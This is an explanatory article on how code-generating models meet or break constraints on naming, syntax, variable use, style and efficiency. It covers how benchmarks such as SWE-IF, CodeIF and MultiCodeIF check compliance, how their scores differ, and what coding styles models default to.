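# Where code-generating models fail to follow constraints: naming, syntax, variable reuse, style and algorithmic efficiency

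## What coding constraints are and how compliance is checked

Code-generating models are language models that write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. The user has to describe what the program should do, and often also specifies how to write it. Researchers call these additional requirements constraints. For example, a teacher may rule out a technique the class has not learned yet, a company may want every name in its code to follow one pattern, and an engineer with millions of records may need a method that stays fast on all of them. Models often produce code that works but violates such constraints.

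A constraint is a stated requirement on the form or performance of code, beyond correctness, which means that the code passes tests of its output. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a prompt that asks for a Fibonacci function written with a loop. A version that uses a loop and a version that calls itself repeatedly both pass the tests, but only the first meets the constraint.

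*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 Python tasks, defines constraints more broadly, as any explicit requirement on how code should be written or behave, such as rounding the result to two decimal places. An ordinary output test would catch a violation of that requirement, so the benchmark's compliance figures partly measure correctness.

Constraints can be divided into five kinds, following *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores correctness and compliance separately in eight programming languages:

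- Naming constraints govern what functions and variables are called, for example camelCase, in which a capital letter opens every word after the first (`totalPrice`).
- Syntax constraints require or forbid a construct of the programming language. "No recursion" forbids a function that calls itself.
- Variable constraints limit which variables the code creates, for example by asking it to reuse one variable and add no temporary ones.
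- Style constraints concern layout, such as the number of lines or the place of comments.
- Efficiency constraints limit time or memory. A common one is to avoid O(n^2), meaning work that grows with the square of the input's size.

### One task, two correct answers

A prompt might ask for a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns how many different values it contains, so the list 3, 5, 3 gives 2. The prompt might also add five constraints. Names must be in camelCase, and the function must not use recursion. It must store any intermediate result in its parameter and create no other variables. It must be at most three lines long, with a single comment on the line directly above it. Its running time must grow more slowly than the square of the list's length.

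This recursive version is correct and breaks all five:

```python
def count_distinct(item_list):
    if not item_list:
        return 0
    first_item = item_list[0]
    rest_items = item_list[1:]
    # leave out an item that appears again later
    is_repeat = first_item in rest_items
    return count_distinct(rest_items) + (not is_repeat)
```

It takes the first item off the list, looks for another copy of it in the rest, and then calls itself on the rest. The next version relies on Python's `set`, a collection that keeps one copy of each value, and meets every constraint:

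```python
# Count the different values in a list.
def countDistinct(itemList):
    itemList = set(itemList)
    return len(itemList)
```

A static check, which is a program that inspects code without running it, can detect most of the difference between the two functions. In Python, such a check can use the built-in `ast` module, which turns source text into a syntax tree where every definition, assignment and call is a node with its parts beneath it.

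| Constraint | What the check tests | Recursive version | Set version |
|---|---|---|---|
| camelCase names | Every function, parameter and variable name starts in lower case and has no underscore | Fails on all five names | Passes |
| No recursion | No call inside the function uses the function's own name | Fails on the last line | Passes |
| One variable, no temporaries | Only the parameter's name receives a value | Fails on three new variables | Passes |
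| Three lines, comment above | Last line number minus first, plus one, is at most 3; the only comment sits one line above the definition | Fails: eight lines, comment on the sixth | Passes |
| Slower growth than n^2 | No loop sits inside another loop | Passes, wrongly | Passes |

Even the easy checks have gaps. A one-word name such as `items` fits both camelCase and snake_case. The recursion test misses functions that call each other. Python's syntax tree leaves out comments, so a check on their placement has to read the raw text.

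Checking the tree does not work for efficiency. The recursive version contains no loop, but it repeats work through the operator `in`, which scans the list, and the slice `[1:]`, which copies it. A nested loop can be harmless if the inner loop always runs a fixed number of times. A better rule would catch this example, but no static check can determine how running time grows for every possible program.

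### Time complexity and big-O notation

Time complexity describes how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the input size, n. Big-O notation gives an upper bound on that growth, ignoring constant factors. A step count T(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀.

When all the values differ, the recursive version compares the first item with n − 1 others, the next with n − 2, and so on down to zero. The total is n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is O(n²). The set version adds each item once, in roughly constant time, so it takes O(n) time. Sorting the list and then counting the places where neighbours differ would take O(n log n).

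At n = 100,000 and ten million steps a second, the pairwise method needs about 5 billion comparisons and takes more than eight minutes. Sorting needs about 1.7 million steps and takes about a sixth of a second, and the set needs 100,000 insertions and takes a hundredth of a second. The pairwise time assumes loops rather than recursion, since Python by default stops a function after about 1,000 nested calls. At n = 100 the pairwise method makes 4,950 comparisons and finishes at once, so tests on short lists don't detect inefficient code.

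Big-O gives only an upper limit, so an O(n) function is technically also O(n^2). "Avoid O(n^2)" therefore means growth slower than n^2. Big-O also describes memory use. The set version may store up to n values, so it would violate a limit of O(1) extra memory, which is a fixed amount whatever the input. A complexity target is a time or memory complexity that the prompt requires. Gunnu and colleagues give O(n log n) time as an example.

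### Three ways of checking

Static checks suit naming, syntax, variable and most style constraints. Zhong and colleagues wrote one for each of 30 constraints, and 27 of these checks use Ruff, a linter (a program that flags breaches of coding rules). To test a limit of 79 characters a line, their script runs Ruff on the code with only that rule switched on, and the code passes if Ruff flags nothing. The same code always gets the same result. However, static checks only work for constraints that someone can state as a rule, so a program can count the branches in a function but can't check whether code is "readable" without a rule that defines it.

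Running the code is the standard way to check correctness. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this method for Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. They wrote 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each and ran the model's answers in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps harmful programs from damaging the machine. They preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution because very different programs can do the same job. Output tests can't check naming or layout constraints, because programs that differ in these ways can produce the same output.

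Evaluators can also check efficiency by timing the code as it runs. When the input doubles, the running time of an O(n) function roughly doubles and that of a typical O(n^2) function roughly quadruples, provided the inputs are large enough for growth to outweigh fixed overhead. The reliability of this check depends on the inputs used. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that correctness results likewise depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

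Researchers check the remaining constraints with a judge model, a language model that receives the constraint and the code and decides whether the code complies. Benchmarks often mix the methods. The MultiCodeIF benchmark, from *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), checks naming, indentation and comments by rule and uses a judge for algorithms, complexity and code quality. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) uses scripts to check exact values and a judge that can work inside the repository (the project's files) to check matters such as programming paradigm. Gunnu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to judge even correctness, without running any tests.

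A judge's reliability depends on what it is asked. In *CodeIF*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) split their constraints into small yes-or-no items and had three experts label 150 cases. The judge's verdicts correlated with the experts' at 0.87, about as well as the experts' correlated with each other (0.85). *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports close agreement between a judge and checks that run code.

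*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison using coding agents, which are models that read files, edit them and run tools over many steps. Five engineers labelled 480 items, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 89.4%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.86 where a deterministic check would have sufficed and 0.69 on requirements about order or priority. In 41.2% of the disagreements, the evidence met only part of a requirement, and the judge tended to pass these cases, so judges of this kind will make compliance look somewhat better than it is.

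LLM judges also make errors that have little to do with the constraint. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that superficial changes that don't affect a program's behaviour can lead a judge to accept incorrect code it had rejected. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the judge missed faulty behaviour in 37% of the programs it wrongly accepted, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly required.

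*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that LLM judges often score programs too low, and that rule-based measures are better at identifying high-quality code. This does not contradict the leniency that Zhu and colleagues saw on single requirements, because it concerns grading whole programs on a scale. For efficiency constraints, a judge's verdict depends on how well the model understands complexity, so a timing test on large inputs is better evidence.

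### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, task t comes with $r_t$ constraints, and the model's answer meets $m_t$ of them. The compliance rate is the average share of constraints met:

$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{m_1}{r_1}+\frac{m_2}{r_2}+\cdots+\frac{m_N}{r_N}\right)$$

The full-compliance rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint at once:

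$$\text{full-compliance rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } m_t = r_t}{N}$$

If one answer meets all five constraints and another meets four of the five, the compliance rate is 90% and the full-compliance rate is 50%. Zhu and colleagues pool the constraints of all tasks before averaging, which gives more weight to tasks with more constraints. The abbreviation "CSR" can be misleading, because Gunnu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both use it for the full-compliance rate.

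The two rates can differ widely. On the real-world programming tasks of Zhong and colleagues, with five constraints per task, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 4 Opus reached a compliance rate of 85.60% but a full-compliance rate of 46.75%. A gap of about this size would be expected even if the constraints didn't affect one another, because five constraints that each had an independent 85.6% chance of being met would all be met 46% of the time. A low full-compliance rate on a long list therefore doesn't prove that models have special trouble combining constraints, as Zhu and colleagues also caution.

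Correctness has its own score, pass@1, the chance that a single answer passes all the tests. It belongs to a family that Chen and colleagues estimate by drawing n answers to each problem and counting the c that pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

This is the chance that at least one of k answers passes. For k = 1 the expression in brackets simplifies to c/n, so 50 passing answers out of 200 give a pass@1 of 25% on that problem. Yang and colleagues report pass@1 twice, once for tests of the code's output and once for a separate function that checks the constraints.

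Separate scores for correctness and compliance do not show how often an answer is both correct and compliant. If 60% of answers are correct and 50% are fully compliant, the overlap could be between 10% and 50%. Gunnu and colleagues therefore count the answers that meet both criteria.

### How training shapes a code model

Developers train a code model in stages, and passing tests plays a large part in the last one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, and so picks up the names, layouts and constructs common there. Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests, which can include constraints, paired with good answers. Yang and colleagues tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on such pairs and raised its pass@1 for constraints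 from 20.7% to 34.2%. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rewards them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zhong and colleagues note that a dominant reward is whether the code passes its tests. That reward is the same whether or not the code meets a constraint on its form.

A model's default is what it writes when the prompt leaves a choice open. A default-opposing constraint forbids or replaces that default, and the same instruction can oppose the default in one programming language but not in another. For example, Java programmers write variable names in camelCase by convention, while Python's official style guide recommends snake_case. A request for camelCase therefore opposes the default in Python, but in Java the model would probably have used camelCase anyway.

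## Benchmark results for naming, syntax, variable and style constraints

Four benchmarks published in 2025 measure how often models meet constraints on the form of their code. The benchmarks differ in how many constraints they attach to a task and how they check whether the code meets them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Constraints per task | Method of checking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCodeIF | 2,021 in 14 languages | One in 1,526 tasks, two to four in the other 495 | Rules or GPT-4-Turbo, depending on the constraint | 6, up to April 2025 |
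| CodeIF | 1,200 in Java, Python, Go and C++ | 12.9 on average | GPT-4 | 35, from around the end of 2024 or earlier |
| CIFE | 1,000 in Python | About 7 | GPT-4o-mini | 14, up to early 2025 |
| SWE-IF | 2,195 in Python | One to five | Ruff and other fixed rules | 31, up to GPT-5 (August 2025) |

None of these benchmarks includes results for a model from 2026, so their absolute rates describe systems at least a year old. Their categories only partly match the division into naming, syntax, variable and style constraints. MultiCodeIF counts names and comments as style, while SWE-IF has a separate category for documentation. *MTAC-IFBench*, a newer benchmark for coding agents, puts layout, naming and restrictions on over-engineering under style.

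### Naming

In a typical naming failure, the model falls back on the usual style of the language. Yan and colleagues, who built CodeIF, report that models often ignored a request for PascalCase variable names, in which every word starts with a capital. The models wrote lower-case names or put underscores between the words:

```python
# Constraint: variable names in PascalCase
current_power = 40      # typical answer, violates it
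CurrentPower = 40       # complies
```

Few published results cover naming alone. MultiCodeIF has a constraint type for naming conventions but reports results only for nine broad categories, one of which combines naming with indentation, braces, comments and the placement of declarations. The published SWE-IF results have no naming category either.

CodeIF comes closest to measuring naming separately, because two of its eight categories consist entirely of naming constraints. One category covers classes, and the other covers interfaces, which list the functions that a class must provide. In each category, one constraint gives the exact name of a class or interface the code must define, and another sets a convention for all class or interface names. The 35 models' average compliance rate was 64.1% for classes and 59.8% for interfaces. Scores for classes ranged from 26.0% for Meta's small Llama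 3.2 1B to 87.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

These averages probably understate how well models handle naming itself, because a model that defines no class also fails the constraint on the class's name. Python also has no dedicated interface construct, so a judge must decide whether a substitute counts. However, PascalCase is already the usual convention for class names in Python and Java, so some of the constraints match the default. Yan and colleagues don't separate these from those that go against it.

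### Syntax

Prohibitions cause a common kind of syntax failure. Yan and colleagues found that models told to make decisions without `if` statements still wrote them, although a lookup table would have done the job:

```python
# Constraint: no if statement
def ticket_price(kind):         # typical answer, violates it
    if kind == "student":
        return 5
    return 10

def ticket_price(kind):         # complies
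    return {"student": 5}.get(kind, 10)
```

CodeIF groups such constraints as "structural control". This category has ten constraint templates, one requiring and one forbidding each of five constructs: a named data structure, the `for` loop, the `while` loop, the `if` statement and the `switch` statement. The 35 models averaged 50.4% in this category, the lowest of the eight. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 73.2%.

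Requirements to use something seem easier to follow. The environment category of MultiCodeIF asks for a particular programming language, library, function or language feature, such as a lambda expression in Kotlin, and the six models tested averaged 73.9% on it. The comparison is only suggestive because the two benchmarks use different tasks, models and checks. A direct comparison would need separate results for CodeIF's paired constraints, but Yan and colleagues publish only the combined rate.

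Rates are higher on SWE-IF, which covers newer models. Zhong and colleagues report results by category for seven leading models of 2025, with five constraints per task. For "logic and code patterns", which includes a limit on the number of branches in a function, these models averaged 85.1% on real-world programming tasks and 71.9% on contest problems. Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 70.9% to 49.6%. Part of the drop may be because contest problems often require a program to distinguish many cases, which is harder within the recommended limit of two to four branches per function.

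### Variables

Variable constraints can set a variable's name, type or starting value, or limit which variables the code creates. The limits are easy to violate because models tend to give each intermediate result its own name:

```python
# Constraint: reuse the parameter and create no other variables
def clean(text):                # violates it
    stripped = text.strip()
    lowered = stripped.lower()
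    return lowered

def clean(text):                # complies
    text = text.strip()
    text = text.lower()
    return text
```

CodeIF has the largest set of variable constraints, with 2,815, or 18% of the benchmark. The 35 models averaged 61.0% on them, and scored higher only in the function and class categories. CodeIF describes DeepSeek-V3 as relatively weak at handling variables, but in its results DeepSeek-V3 has the highest variable score of any model, 86.6%, well above the 73.2% it scored for structural control.

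However, the 61.0% is little evidence of how well models follow reuse constraints, because none of the nine templates in this category concerns reuse. The templates ask for a variable or enumeration with a given name, a naming convention, a type, an initial value, or a variable that is or is not global or constant. Many of them require the model to add something specific, whereas a reuse constraint forbids it to add anything.

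The other benchmarks don't test variable reuse either. None of MultiCodeIF's 27 types covers it, and the closest requires declarations at the top of a function. One example constraint in CIFE requires a function to update a grid "without using additional memory", but a program can create several small variables and still use almost no extra memory. None of the five constraints that Zhong and colleagues print in full limits variables. Reuse is easy to check by rule, so the gap comes from the choice of constraints.

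### Style and documentation

Style failures can be tiny. A docstring is a description that a Python programmer places inside a function or at the top of a file. Python's official docstring guide, PEP 257, asks for a full stop at the end of its first line, and for a docstring on the file as well as on each public function:

```python
# Constraint: docstrings that follow PEP 257
def area(width, height):        # violates it
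    """Compute the area of a rectangle"""
    return width * height
```

```python
"""Functions for simple shapes."""   # complies

def area(width, height):
    """Compute the area of a rectangle."""
    return width * height
```

In SWE-IF, documentation had the lowest average of any constraint category. The seven leading models met 70.5% of documentation constraints on real-world tasks and 67.5% on contest problems, compared with 79.8% and 82.8% for coding style. Documentation wasn't the weakest category for every model, although Zhong and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest. On both sets of tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini did better on documentation than on style, and Kimi K2 did worst on logic.

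SWE-IF's constraint definitions probably explain part of the result. The documentation check shown in the paper runs all of Ruff's docstring rules and fails on a single violation, so a model could follow nearly all the rules and still score zero. The line-length check runs only one rule.

In MultiCodeIF, six models follow coding style constraints at a lower average rate, 53.2%, with fairly similar scores ranging from 43.8% to 60.6%. CodeIF has no style category, but its "global" category includes limits on line and function length alongside other whole-program rules, such as a ban on a keyword. Models average 54.2% in that category, and Yan and colleagues note that they often overlook line limits.

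### Explicit and implicit constraints

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, the MultiCodeIF paper, concludes that models do well on explicit constraints (over 70%) and badly on implicit or abstract ones (below 40%). It defines implicit constraints as common but unstated expectations, such as fitting in with existing code. Its category results for single-constraint tasks don't support the claim about explicit constraints.

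| Category | Example | Type | Average of six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Use the pandas library | Explicit | 73.9% | 66.9–78.9% |
| Code context | Use the method in the supplied code | Implicit | 72.5% | 60.0–81.7% |
| Exemplar | Follow the example code | Implicit | 60.5% | 33.8–75.4% |
| Algorithm | Use dynamic programming | Explicit | 57.2% | 42.4–69.7% |
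| Coding style | Use snake_case for variables | Explicit | 53.2% | 43.8–60.6% |
| Scenario | Write for an algorithm competition | Implicit | 52.6% | 28.3–76.7% |
| Data structure | Keep the list to 100 elements | Explicit | 49.9% | 41.8–55.2% |
| Interface specification | Return a list | Explicit | 47.3% | 39.9–51.7% |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | Explicit | 32.0% | 2.0–67.0% |

The developers report slightly different averages: 73.6% for environment, 71.3% for code context, 51.8% for coding style, 49.3% for data structure and 33.0% for code quality. They present these as averages over all six models, but the figures match the averages over five, excluding the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

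Only one explicit category exceeds 70%, and no implicit category falls below 50%. With each category weighted equally, the implicit ones average 61.9% and the explicit ones 52.3%. Code quality lowers the explicit average, but a vague request for readable code arguably belongs with the implicit constraints. Moving it there nearly eliminates the difference, with averages of 56.3% for explicit and 54.4% for implicit constraints. The developers reach their conclusion partly by describing code context and exemplar as explicit in their discussion, although they list both as implicit.

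They also contrast concrete constraints with abstract ones, which fits the results somewhat better. Environment and code context are concrete because they involve specific things, such as a library or a method, that the model can copy from the prompt. Code quality is abstract and has the lowest average, but scores varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B scored 5% and 2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the six models, scored 67.0%, higher than its 58.8% for coding style, so the abstract constraint was not especially hard for it.

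Zhong and colleagues suggest that models reliably follow constraints whose effect shows in one specific place in the code. The seven models they tested averaged 98.7% on error handling and 99.3% on library constraints in real-world tasks. One such constraint is to replace Python's older names for file errors with the current name, `OSError`. A naming convention or a line limit has to hold throughout the program, so the model has many chances to break it. This explanation doesn't account for interface specification, which averages 47.3% even though a function's return type appears in only one or two places.

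CIFE covers a wider range of requirements. Gunnu and colleagues took tasks from four existing datasets, including real chatbot conversations and data science exercises. For each task, GPT-4o-mini selected the relevant categories from a list of 13, extracted the constraints already present and wrote new ones. It then removed vague or irrelevant constraints with help from human annotators. The team worked the remaining constraints into the task so that the tested model received one continuous instruction instead of a list.

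The models did relatively well at handling input and output and at robustness to errors. Security and privacy constraints were the hardest, along with optimization, which includes time complexity. Gunnu and colleagues show these results only in a chart, without giving rates by category. Their categories also do not match the division by form. A ban on built-in sorting functions counts as code structure, and a requirement to include comments counts as documentation, so even exact rates would not show how well models follow syntax or style constraints alone.

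### How failures add up

An answer that misses one constraint can be unusable even if it meets the rest. MultiCodeIF measures how often models meet every constraint, using a sequence of data-structure tasks that each add one constraint to the previous task. For example, the tasks might first require a certain structure, then a certain operation on it, then a maximum size. GPT-4o's full-compliance rate fell from 54.5% with one constraint to 35.2% with two, 26.1% with three and 18.8% with four. The abstract presents 54.5% and 18.8% as if they applied to models generally, but the average across the five models tested fell from 49.3% to 15.7%.

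On tasks with four constraints, GPT-4o's compliance rate was 42.4%. If failures were independent, its full-compliance rate would be about 3.2% (0.424⁴). The measured rate was almost six times as high, so failures tend to occur together in the same tasks. If every answer met either all its constraints or none, the full-compliance rate would also be 42.4%.

Differences between tasks can explain this, because a model may meet all four constraints on a familiar structure and fail most of them on an unfamiliar one. Uneven difficulty among the constraints can't explain it, because the product of four unequal chances is lower than the product of four equal chances with the same average.

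The same calculation gives very different results for the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Constraints | Compliance rate | Full compliance if independent | Full compliance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCodeIF, GPT-4o | 4 | 42.4% | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| MultiCodeIF, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 43.9% | 3.7% | 20.6% |
| CodeIF, GPT-4o (November 2024) | 12.9 on average | 74.8% | 2.4% | 38.3% |
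| CIFE, GPT-4o (August 2024) | About 7 | 92.4% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| SWE-IF real-world tasks, GPT-5 | 5 | 81.8% | 36.6% | 34.4% |
| SWE-IF contest problems, GPT-5 | 5 | 82.8% | 39.0% | 41.0% |

The expected rates for CodeIF and CIFE are rough because they are based on the average number of constraints per task. Tasks with fewer constraints are much easier to complete, so the true expected rates would be somewhat higher. That could explain part of the small difference in CIFE, but hardly the gap between 2.4% and 38.3% in CodeIF.

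Whether a model's failures on different constraints occur together probably depends mostly on how related the constraints are. In MultiCodeIF, all four constraints concern the same data structure, so a model that picks the wrong structure is likely to miss the required operation too. In CodeIF, some constraints depend on others. For example, a class can't contain the required methods if the model never defined the class. SWE-IF combines largely unrelated constraints, such as a line limit and a docstring convention, and the failures look almost independent.

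The two kinds of benchmark also give different results on whether each constraint becomes harder to follow when others are added. GPT-4o's compliance rate in MultiCodeIF fell from 54.5% to 42.4% as the number of constraints rose from one to four. The constraints may interfere with each other, or the later ones may simply be harder, since every level adds a new one. In SWE-IF, the seven leading models averaged 84.3% with one constraint and 81.0% with five on real-world tasks, so most of their drop in full compliance comes from having more constraints to fail.

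In SWE-IF, the order in which constraints were listed had a small effect on how well models followed them. On real-world tasks, models followed the first constraint best and the middle ones worst. Claude 4 Opus, for instance, met 87.5% of constraints listed first and 84.0% of those listed fourth.

Putting five constraints in one prompt also reduced correctness, lowering average pass@1 on real-world tasks by about 6% of its original value. When Zhong and colleagues instead asked for working code first and then added the constraints one at a time, full compliance rose by 3 to 4.5 percentage points, but the loss of correctness grew to about 9%. The pattern varied by model, and Claude 4 Opus became slightly more accurate when given all five constraints at once.

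Zhong and colleagues also compared their correctness and compliance scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. A combination of the two scores matched the coding ratings better than either score alone. Compliance predicted people's rankings of the models better than correctness did on real-world tasks, while correctness was the better predictor on contest problems.

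### Errors of measurement

One model can score very differently on two benchmarks. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o met 92.4% of constraints in CIFE but only 73.4% on SWE-IF's real-world tasks with five constraints. This is partly because the benchmarks select constraints differently. Zhong and colleagues started from more than 800 Ruff rules and removed constraints that Gemini 2.5 Flash already met over 90% of the time without any loss of correctness. Gunnu and colleagues tended to remove constraints that were hard to verify. In their worked example, the final step drops the requirements to write docstrings and to use a separate function for each operation, both typical constraints on style and structure.

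Selection also affects how the CIFE results read. In their summary, Gunnu and colleagues say that strong models exceed 90% partial compliance while full compliance stays between 39% and 66%. But their best model, o3-mini, reached 84.0% full compliance, and every model above 90% partial compliance reached at least 58.6% full compliance.

GPT-4o-mini wrote many of the constraints in CIFE and also judged whether the answers met them, so misunderstanding a constraint could affect both steps. Gunnu and colleagues compared the judge with two professional developers. It agreed with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) about as much as they agreed with each other (0.84). This suggests that the judge's verdicts are reliable on average, but doesn't show how accurate they are for each type of constraint.

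CodeIF uses GPT-4 to judge every constraint, including limits on line length, which a linter can measure exactly but a language model may miscount. GPT-4 receives all of a task's constraints together and returns a single list of verdicts, so if it misreads the program, several verdicts can be wrong at once. This may add to the strong clustering in that benchmark.

A fixed rule can reject code that satisfies the user. For example, a check that bans `if` statements by searching for the word "if" would also reject Python's conditional expression, `5 if student else 10`, which Yan and colleagues treat as an acceptable alternative. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis can occasionally give false results in complex code.

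The scores for interface specification in MultiCodeIF may reflect such a problem. The four large models come from three companies and differ by up to 40 percentage points on code quality, yet all score between 49.7% and 51.7% here. It would be surprising if they all failed about half the time on constraints as simple as "return a list". Perhaps some checks require something that correct code can omit, such as a declared return type in Python. The models may also share real weaknesses on the same tasks, and only results for individual tasks could show which explanation is right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall rate rose from 63.0% to 83.4% in four rounds when it was told which constraints had failed, so many of the failures were avoidable.

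Code can pass a check simply because it contains nothing the check applies to. For example, a program that handles no file errors can't use an outdated name for them, so it passes the `OSError` constraint. Zhong and colleagues reduced this risk by having a model select relevant constraints for each task, and two of the researchers judged all 500 constraints in a sample to be relevant. Even a relevant constraint goes untested if the code avoids the situation it covers, so the rates near 100% for error handling and libraries may be too high.

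*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow the policies of software projects. Each check first looks for code to which the rule applies. If it finds none, the result is "inapplicable" and doesn't count as compliance. If a check defined that code too narrowly, it would mark real violations as inapplicable.

**Contradictory constraints.** Models can also fail because no program could satisfy every constraint. Yan and colleagues give the example of asking for a `switch` statement in Python, which has no such statement (its newer `match` statement does a similar job). When they had GPT-4 adapt the lists of constraints to each task, they told it to modify conflicting constraints if possible and to delete as few as it could. Some contradictions may therefore have remained in the benchmark.

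*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) classified 47 constraint failures and attributed 10 to conflict. Its definition of conflict includes some constraints that only go against a model's usual approach, so the number of true contradictions may be lower. The paper recommends that strict benchmarks mark such cases as contested instead of counting them as ordinary failures.

A constraint can also conflict with the correctness tests. One SWE-IF constraint requires the model to replace Python's `open()` with newer file functions from the `pathlib` library. Zhong and colleagues warn that this can break tests that substitute a fake version of `open()`, because the program no longer calls it. Code that does what the user asked is then marked incorrect, so part of the measured loss of correctness may come from the tests.

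## What models write when no constraint is given

If models break constraints by falling back on their defaults, those defaults should show up when the prompt leaves a choice open. Researchers therefore collect many answers to such prompts and count how often each option appears. Most of these studies compare models with human programmers, and the results depend on which programmers they include and how much of the code the prompt supplies.

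### Names

Models tend to write longer names than people do, and in Python they use snake_case (lower-case words joined by underscores) more often. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared human and model solutions to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The human solutions date from before 2020. Six models from around early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either wrote a solution from the problem description or revised a human one. One revision changed `ml` and `mlt` to `max_length` and `current_length`. Most models also avoided single-letter names and names ending in a digit.

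Contest programmers write fast and rarely maintain their code, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Xu and colleagues accept that their collection doesn't represent human code as a whole.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) used a more typical human sample of 787,562 functions from open-source projects, each paired with versions by three models. The human function names in Python averaged 13.7 characters, and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, averaged 17.6. The other two models averaged 13.2 and 13.8, but their prompts included the human function's signature, the line that contains its name and parameters, so their averages are weak evidence of what they would have chosen without it.

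The same problem affects the results for C, where the human names were the longest. Improta and colleagues suggest that C programmers already use descriptive names, which leaves models little room to write more descriptive ones. A simpler explanation is that the models copied the names. One prompt for C told the model to use the exact signature provided, and the names it generated averaged 18.31 characters, against 18.33 for the human ones.

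Public code has become more like the code models write. Xu and colleagues also collected 22,074 GitHub repositories that accompany research papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025, and function names grew longer. But some of these trends began before language models were widely used, and variable names in C and C++ grew shorter, although models tend to use longer ones.

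Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, looked for a more direct link. They took repositories created in September 2025 and searched their commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to saved changes, for the words ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and DeepSeek. Repositories with a match had longer names in all six languages studied. In Python, for example, function names averaged 16.0 characters with a match and 13.7 without. They also followed each language's prevailing style more closely:

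| Language | Prevailing style for function names | Share without a match | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| Rust | snake_case | 66.0% | 77.9% |
| Java | camelCase | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| Go | camelCase | 88.6% | 93.8% |

The camelCase figures include PascalCase. The Python levels are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because the two studies sampled different kinds of repository and counted names differently.

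If models caused these differences, they default to the naming convention of the language they are writing rather than one style for all languages. But a commit message may mention ChatGPT because the program uses ChatGPT, and many programmers use a model without saying so. Projects that mention AI tools may also differ in other ways that affect naming. Tamura and Tsugawa therefore claim only an association. They also found that naming styles in new Python repositories became about 20% less varied between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, which is consistent with the spread of shared tools but doesn't prove that they caused it.

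### Variables, comments and layout

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of style differences, first published in 2024. The study covered CodeLlama, StarCoder2, two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4. All five models are now old, and all except GPT-4 lacked instruction tuning, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

Each model made ten attempts at 230 Python functions from real projects. The team kept the correct answers, 1,179 of them after removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, and three annotators compared each one line by line with the project's own solution. They found 24 types of difference, which they sorted into five groups:

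| Group | Example of a difference | Differences per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions and statements | Building a list in one expression or in several steps | 73.1 |
| Formatting | Using blank lines to separate blocks of code | 52.4 |
| Fault tolerance | Checking the input before using it | 24.3 |
| Control flow | Using a `for` loop or a `while` loop | 18.0 |
| Semantics | Naming a variable `i` or `index` | 7.5 |

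The most common single type was the choice of function. In some cases the human solution called a helper function from the same project, while the model used one of Python's built-in functions to do the same job. Two other differences matter more for constraints on form. The human programmers tended to build lists with a list comprehension, a compact one-line expression, where the models used a loop. GPT-4 and the DeepSeek-Coder models also created more intermediate variables. A made-up example shows both habits:

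```python
def squares(numbers):           # closer to the human solutions
    return [n * n for n in numbers]

def squares(numbers):           # closer to the models' solutions
    result = []
    for number in numbers:
        square = number * number
        result.append(square)
    return result
```

Depending on the model, between 66% and 90% of the correct answers differed in style from the human solution. Two human programmers would often differ too, so judging this gap requires knowing how often they do. Wang and colleagues don't report that figure, though they had annotators write new solutions to 42 of the tasks and found that the taxonomy still held.

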